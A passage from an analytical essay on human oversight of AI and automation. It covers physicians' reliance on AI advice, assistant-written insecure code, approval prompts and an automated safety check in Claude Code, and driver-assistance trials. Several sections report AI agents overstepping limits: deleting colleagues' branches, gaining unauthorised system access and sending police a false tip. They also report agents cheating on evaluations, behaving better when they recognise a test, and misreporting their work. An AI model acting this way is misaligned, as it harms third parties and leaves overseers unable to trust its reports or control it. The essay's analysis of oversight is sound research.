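Physicians in the group with planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large.

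The paper attributes this to automation bias, but the trial's comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. Some physicians in the error group may have missed diagnoses that they would also have missed without advice but would have made with correct advice. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice leads to much worse diagnoses than correct advice does, but not how often physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice.

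Doctors also miss errors when their task is to check a draft. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20. A summary from the medical reference service epocrates adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

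Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with notes from ordinary consultations. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this was a test for systematic differences across many notes, and it could easily have missed a few wrong diagnoses that doctors had accepted from the chatbot.

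### Doctors who reject right advice

Trials that plant errors in the advice are designed to find overtrust, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both overtrust and distrust. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer with cited sources from an assistant called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer.

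The table shows what happened when either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first.

| | CORA right, physician wrong: took the advice | CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a source supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Physician thought no source did | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 of 23 cases in which a physician abandoned a right answer because a source seemed to support a wrong one. This is a real danger, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't vary the citations, so a persuasive wrong answer may have led physicians both to rate its sources favourably and to change their minds.

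The same table shows that distrust was the more common error. Physicians abandoned a correct answer for CORA's wrong one at most 17 times, but failed to take its correct advice 61 times. The published counts imply that CORA was correct in 87.5% of the cases, so the physicians would have got more answers right by always accepting its advice. The study didn't assess how serious each mistake would be for a patient, so the counts don't show which error was more harmful.

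Looking at the sources was also a good strategy. By the physicians' majority judgement, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% where none did. Relying on source support misled physicians in the minority of cases where it didn't match whether the answer was right. The length of an explanation, by contrast, gave participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments no useful information.

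Other trials have found doctors doing worse than the assistant they were using. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how clinicians and GPT-4 worked together by setting up a version that compared its diagnoses with the clinician's and critiqued both. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when GPT-4 gave its opinion first, and 82% when it gave a second opinion. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than the clinicians who used it. After getting the second opinion, clinicians improved their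 final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

GPT-4's second opinion was influenced by the clinician's own diagnoses. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them beforehand, but only 3% of the time if it hadn't. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice. Nearly all of the clinicians said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

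Reviews and meta-analyses from 2026, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varies a lot, and publication bias may inflate the estimates. Wrong advice can still mislead doctors even where an assistant improves their average performance.

### Insecure code

Insecure code can work normally for years, so its users may not notice the flaw. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and 14 did not. The group with the assistant produced secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. In a database task, 36% of that group and 7% of the other left the program open to SQL injection,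 in which an attacker enters text that the database runs as a command.

Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the worst results. On a task about restricting access to files, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

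The study became a standard example of false confidence, but its evidence that the assistant made code less secure is fairly weak. After the researchers adjusted for experience and multiple testing, the assistant had no significant effect on overall security in any single task. Across all five tasks, the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

Later studies with newer models did not find that assistants made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among developers whose programs worked, average security scores out of 5 were higher with Gemini (2.07 for the free version and 2.26 for the paid one) than without AI (1.81), but the differences were not statistically significant. Of the programs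 written without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely. The share was less than half that with either version of Gemini.

Misplaced confidence has persisted, both with and without an assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. None of the working or nearly working programs was fully secure. Developers acknowledged that their solution was insecure in only three of 44 cases with Copilot and eight of 44 without it, not a significant difference.

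However, Copilot did help people write working programs. In the harder task, which required access to a user's Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. All of these programs were insecure. An insecure program does harm only if it runs, so an assistant can double the number of dangerous programs in use without making any one of them less secure.

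Most developers did not ask Copilot about security, even though the researchers had said they would assess it. Only two deliberately raised the subject. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the saved code, it corrected 13 of 14 uses of outdated or unspecified security protocols, but only 42% of the programs that failed to check that they were connecting to the right server. Interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggest that developers do not ask partly because, with an assistant, they think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. This puts them in the monitoring role that Bainbridge warned about.

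### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The physicians who rejected CORA's correct answers resemble participants in older experiments on forecasting. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion" in five studies. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the algorithm's earlier forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who had made the same mistake.

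In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 60 kg, is advised that it's 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

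The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst's became averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made them less accurate. A physician who sees an assistant disagree with an answer they have just given is an expert defending their own judgement, so some resistance to good advice is likely.

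Labels can have a similar effect on experts. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, whereas the ratings of the six who didn't know showed no significant difference. With so few physicians, this could be partly due to who happened to be in each group. Among the public, labelling an answer as AI-written had little effect on most ratings, although people trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

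Algorithm aversion depends on people noticing an error, which users of AI assistants often can't do. A developer notices right away when suggested code crashes, but usually doesn't notice when it leaves a database open to attack. People may therefore lose trust in an assistant because of harmless mistakes they can see, and still trust it after dangerous ones they never discover.

### Better models and less checking

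Many of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the measured error rates are out of date. People's ability to spot errors may change more slowly. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were no better at judging GPT-4o's answers than GPT-3.5's, although the two models answered different kinds of questions.

As assistants improve, people will probably check them less. In the joint risk formula, f is here the rate of wrong advice and m is the share of wrong advice that the user fails to catch. The driver in the earlier example missed only 2% of failures at first, so m could rise by a factor of up to 50. The physicians checking drafted messages already missed at least 65% of the errors, so m could rise by a factor of at most about 1.5. If a new model made 40% fewer errors, fewer errors would reach patients than before, even if the physicians stopped checking.

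Better models should therefore make this kind of advice safer, provided that the remaining errors aren't more serious and people don't start asking the assistant riskier questions. Careful users have more to lose if they become less careful. When the physicians in Chanda's study saw no supporting source, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in two of 25 cases, or 8%. If they stopped checking answers without a source, m could rise more than twelvefold.

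Measuring this will get harder as models improve. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 questions, a trial as large as Chanda's, with 736 decisions, would include only about seven errors. Researchers would then have to rely on errors they plant deliberately, which physicians may come to expect.

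## Usage records and approval tests of AI agents

Developers can make an AI agent wait for a person's approval before it acts, so the person can stop a mistake before it does harm. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they were trying to do the task but went further than the user intended. In an example based on the log, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues one command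 to delete all those that match a pattern. A user who glances at the approval prompt sees roughly what they asked for, and to catch the mistake they have to notice that the command also affects their colleagues' copies.

Approval prompts reassure users because the agent seems unable to act without their consent. But a user who reads every command and one who clicks "allow" without looking have the same uneventful record until the agent proposes something dangerous. Even after 1,000 harmless approvals, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful commands is about three per 1,000, by the rule of three.

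Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention after many approval prompts, and reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9%.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

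Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift in how people supervise, rather than to growing complacency, which would also be expected to increase automatic approval. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* similarly describes these records as more nuanced than the idea that nobody reviews anything.

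Some of the rise in interruptions is probably automatic, because a user who has turned prompts off can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Let a be the interruption rate with automatic approval and b the rate with prompts. If these rates are the same for new and experienced users, and sessions have similar numbers of turns, then

0.2a + 0.8b = 5% and 0.4a + 0.6b = 9%

which gives a = 21% and b = 1%. So the change of mode could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21 times as often with prompts off. That is possible, but it's a large difference, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too.

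Experienced users may interrupt more often because they pay closer attention. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on more challenging tasks, which need more human input. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and 25% of an experienced user's, and the users interrupt in 5% and 9% of turns respectively. If every interruption stopped a problem, the new user would stop half of the problems, while the experienced user would stop only 36% despite interrupting more often.

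Users' reasons for interrupting also only partly support the idea of better supervision. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone. Users who interrupted were evidently watching the agent, but mostly to get the work done. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, which could mean that such actions were rare or that users didn't notice them.

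Records from Anthropic's other customers show less human involvement in difficult work, where better-aimed supervision should also concentrate. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This needn't be carelessness, since approving every step is less practical in a long task, and a complex task isn't always a dangerous one. Still, it is hard to describe this pattern as people directing their attention where it is most needed.

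The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have always preferred to work without approval prompts. Claude Code also started users on manual approval by default, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they wanted.

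Interruptions work well for mistakes that a user can undo. If the agent edits the wrong file, the user can stop it a minute later and restore the old version, but an email to a customer can't be unsent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the nearly one million in its sample. The user has to stop the agent before it takes such an action, and the usage records can't show how often users would do so.

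### One dangerous command in each session

Researchers can measure this by planting a dangerous command and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic did so before replacing Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The check is an AI model that reviews proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't affect the result.

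By then, users were approving 97% of prompts. Many other commands ran without a prompt. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule that in practice allowed almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore understates how much the agent did without anyone checking.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, which shows that they read some requests and disagree with them. Plans come up less often than commands and concern the choice that users probably care about most. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous.

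For the experiment, an outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

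| | Check blocked the command | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands (plus or minus about two percentage points), and the check stopped 89%. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a human to the check would have stopped only six more commands.

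The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those that it missed, or six of 116. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise as well. Human review would be more useful if people tended to notice what the check missed.

The result also depends on whether the check or the tester makes the final decision. If the check had sent each blocked command back to the tester, and the tester had decided as before, 800 of the 937 would have run. In practice, people would probably refuse more of them, because such prompts would be rarer and would carry a warning.

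Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline matches Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the study assigned the timing at random, people who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

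When the share of dangerous commands that testers catch falls from 17% to 5%, m in the joint risk formula rises from 83% to 95%. Testers then catch less than a third as many dangerous commands as before, but only about 14% more get through, because testers were already missing most of them.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Anthropic published the experiment in the article that announced the automated check as the new default, and the company had a commercial reason to want a favourable result. The article also reports that business users with the check on submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic could choose which tests to run and which to publish. But a moderate bias couldn't account for the whole gap, because developers would have to catch dangerous commands 6.5 times as often as these testers did to match the check.

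The testing environment is a more serious problem. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that researchers wouldn't let them do real damage. The volunteers who followed a robot through smoke may have assumed the same. However, people usually take more care when they know that somebody is evaluating them.

Testers working on somebody else's project also lacked a developer's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant the agent to do. Whether it is dangerous to delete a set of branches, for instance, may depend on who owns them. In most of the misses examined in Anthropic's earlier article, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A developer who read the overwrite command would know that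 they had not asked for it. The six extra catches therefore probably understate what developers would add if they read the commands attentively.

The dangerous commands in the experiment were also meant to be obvious, which should have made them easier for both the testers and the check to catch. Anthropic had earlier tried the check on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic wrote then that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That recommendation is consistent with the experiment if people read a few important commands more carefully than they read many routine ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

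Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

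Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so, like the crash investigations, they don't account for total use. Suppose both ways of working led to 24 harmful sessions over the same amount of use, but the safety systems flagged 381 sessions with manual approval and 1,000 with the automated check. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the harm was equal. Users also choose how to work, and someone making a risky change may prefer to approve each step. A grading model could also make mistakes, and Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

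Two outside firms also tested the check, but Anthropic does not report how people did on either test. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Three Claude models running with the check resisted all 720 attempts. Because these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, it is safer to apply the rule of three to 72 than to 720. Attacks could therefore still work in up to about 4% of such scenarios. Without the check, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so this test shows little about what the check adds.

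Independent research supports some of these findings. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages also missed most of the planted errors. A 2025 study by Sarkar, cited by Anthropic, found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. That fits the rise in automatic approval, but experienced developers may also be better at judging which code to accept.

Public complaints show what users notice when approval fails or is absent. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from technical forums. A language model labelled 622 of them (17%) as involving destructive actions and 121 (3.4%) as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and the rate of misbehaviour can't be calculated from them without knowing how often people used agents. They also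 omit harm that users never discovered.

Other companies are also reducing the number of prompts. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats now lead to an interruption. People might read each prompt more carefully if there were fewer. Testing this would require planted commands with both frequent and infrequent prompts, because the number of interruptions doesn't measure how carefully people read them.

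### Differences that users can't see

How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it does something it shouldn't, which varies greatly between products. The safety company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines scores from both sources.

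| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to how a model scores on this test, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A good score also doesn't carry over to other dangers. The ranking for resistance to prompt injection was quite different, with Google's newest models among the strongest. A user would need what Lee and See call high functional specificity, which means trusting the same model to different degrees for different things.

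Users can't easily learn these differences from experience, because a task that an agent completed by cheating can look like any other finished task. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A user would see only that there was more space. Even a user who detected every instance of cheating would need nearly 600 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a cheating rate of 4.1% from one of 8.0%.

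The smaller gaps in the table are uncertain for Gray Swan as well. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its tests use constructed scenarios, so the scores are not rates of harm in real use.

Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task, so the 34% can't replace Gray Swan's 4.1%. But if the effect is general,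 published scores will make the models that are best at recognising tests look safer than they are.

Fable 5.2 also misreported its work in some of peralice's other tests. Its descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences affected what the code did. At first even peralice thought the automated grader had made mistakes on these runs. Someone who read only the agent's summary would have been unlikely to notice the discrepancy.

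The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose newer models did best in Gray Swan's comparison. All five used shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

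Developers can also be slow to find out what their agents have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on outside servers and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

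In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder. It sent the police a false tip, claiming to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated 18 July and that the police system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

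A more serious incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to be a simulation without internet access, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 records found three similar incidents but missed this one because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the incident in August and then widened the search to 481 million records. A customer deciding how closely to supervise an agent has only the records of their own sessions.

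## Trials of ways to close the gap

Researchers have tested several ways to help people who can't see how often a system fails. These remedies change what people believe, what the system shows them, what they do, or how much depends on them. In the earlier formula for the miss rate, m = a + (1 − a) × e, more accurate beliefs should mainly lower e, the share of visible failures that a driver wrongly leaves to the car. Driver monitoring should mainly lower a, the share of all failures that the driver doesn't see in time. An automatic backup can reduce harm even if a and e stay the same, because it catches some of the failures that the driver misses.

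### Changing what people believe

Telling users about a system's limits is easy, but it often isn't enough. Some drivers in Volvo's test-track study hit the object despite a training session, and wrong advice misled physicians in Pakistan despite their training on AI. Neither study had an untrained group facing the same failures, though, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested the effect of how a system is described to drivers. They trained 96 drivers to expect either a lot or a little from a car's automated steering. They also made the steering either more or less capable, so the description didn't match the car for about half of the drivers. Everyone drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video.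 Midway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

On public roads, drivers trained to expect more from the car had 3.1 times the odds of having both hands off the wheel most of the time, regardless of what the car could actually do. Russell and colleagues describe these drivers as three times as likely to take their hands off, but an odds ratio usually overstates the ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the other drivers had their hands off, an odds ratio of 3.1 would mean that 67% of these drivers did, which is 1.7 times as high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 (no effect) to 9.3.

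On the track, drivers whose training accurately described the more capable car spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time looking away from the road than drivers whose training understated what it could do. If manufacturers understated what their cars can do, the effect on attention would probably wear off. In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems that Russell and colleagues cite, people who read a wrong description of adaptive cruise control corrected their beliefs as they used it.

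Neither the training nor the car's capability significantly affected how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. Several didn't brake for the slow vehicle because they wanted to "see what the car would do", as some of Volvo's employees had. Over the four-hour session, drivers' agreement that they felt safe using the automated steering rose by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and it did not fall significantly after the surprise.

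Drivers changed their behavior after experiencing a failure. Their odds of having both hands off the wheel most of the time fell by half, and the share of time they spent looking away during the video task fell by 8 percentage points. The questionnaires alone would not have revealed this improvement.

Bahner and colleagues' 2008 experiment recorded what people checked before accepting a computer's diagnosis of faults in a simulated plant, and also compared two kinds of training. Some of the 24 participants saw the computer make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, although still not all of them. The result favours experience over warnings, but it comes from a small group tested soon after training. It doesn't show how long the extra checking lasts, or how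 many wrong diagnoses it would catch in a real plant.

Preparing people for failures can also protect their trust without making them safer. In a 2019 simulator experiment, some participants learned in advance why the automation might malfunction and practised with a malfunction, while others got only a brief mention of a safe mode. When the automation later malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 in the less-informed group and from 5.75 to 5.67 in the informed group. Only the less-informed group's dip and recovery were statistically significant, which is weak evidence of a difference between groups of 11 and 12 people. The experiment measured trust rather than how well people caught failures, so a steadier rating could mean that people understood the system or just that the malfunction no longer worried them.

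Practice with takeovers may have a similar effect. In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 students used a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. Over four takeovers, trust rose among students who had started with low trust, but reaction times did not change significantly. The study had no control group, and people chosen for a low first score tend to score higher the next time even without practice. The students had also practised one takeover beforehand, so they may have done most of their learning before the measurements began.

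### Changing what the system shows

A display can alert users when they need to be careful, unlike a training session weeks earlier. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites a 2013 study in which Helldin and colleagues gave some drivers a display of the automation's uncertainty. These drivers took over faster than a comparison group but trusted the car less, so a company that judged the display by customers' trust ratings would have rejected it.

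Showing users how confident a system is doesn't always improve their decisions, however. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in 2020 with people using an AI model to predict incomes. Seeing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right. But their final predictions were no more accurate, partly because they had little knowledge that the model lacked. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one or can safely do nothing.

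Language models can express doubt in words, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's answers when the wording matched the model's own confidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested ways of phrasing doubt with 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Some people still followed wrong answers when the engine used first-person wording.

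Explanations are a more popular remedy, and in theory they let users spot bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them any more than showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

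Accepting more answers, both right and wrong, can still be worthwhile. Suppose an assistant is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and explanations raise the share of answers people accept from 80% to 90%, for right and wrong answers alike. People then accept 90 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. They are better off unless accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. It won't for trivia, but it easily could for a drug dose or a command that deletes a database. The explanations would probably make users feel more confident in either case.

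Later experiments suggest that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking it much easier than solving the maze themselves. A fluent paragraph about a legal question doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the reader may need to know the law to judge it.

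*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to a language model's answers. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give readers something outside the answer to check, but the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often abandoned a right answer when a source merely seemed to support a wrong one. The finding on contradictions suggests that an interface could point them out instead of hiding them to make the answer read better.

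### Changing what people do

Even users who know a system's limits may stop paying attention, so many cars now monitor their drivers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) scored 14 partial automation systems on how well they prevent misuse and inattention. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

To meet the requirements for reminders, a system must give two types of alert, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third type or start slowing the car. If the driver never responds, it must start slowing the car within 35 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,000 feet in ten seconds and two thirds of a mile in 35.

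Ford's systems met all the requirements for reminders, yet their alerts did not prevent the San Antonio crash that killed the Honda's driver. The requirements suit a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, but the Ford's driver kept glancing up. IIHS also found that Ford's systems didn't detect when a driver's hands were holding a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS published this finding nine days after the Philadelphia crash, in which the driver was apparently holding a phone. The ratings encourage better designs, but they can't show that drivers of better-rated cars crash less.

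Penalties may not deter the drivers who most need them. In the month-long Tesla study, 16 warnings escalated to a lockout from Autopilot, and IIHS reports that one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. That driver evidently either preferred repeated lockouts to changing the habit or didn't understand what was causing them. A longer suspension might work better, but the study didn't test one.

Another approach is to keep drivers' hands involved through cooperative steering, which lets them steer within the lane without switching the automation off. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while Tesla's and GM's switched off lane centring when the driver steered. Owners watched videos of three situations and said how many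 hands they would have on the wheel with the automation on. The table shows the share who answered "none".

| Situation | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles nearby | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Passing a pickup and trailer close to the lane line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Passing the same pickup after it has swerved | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

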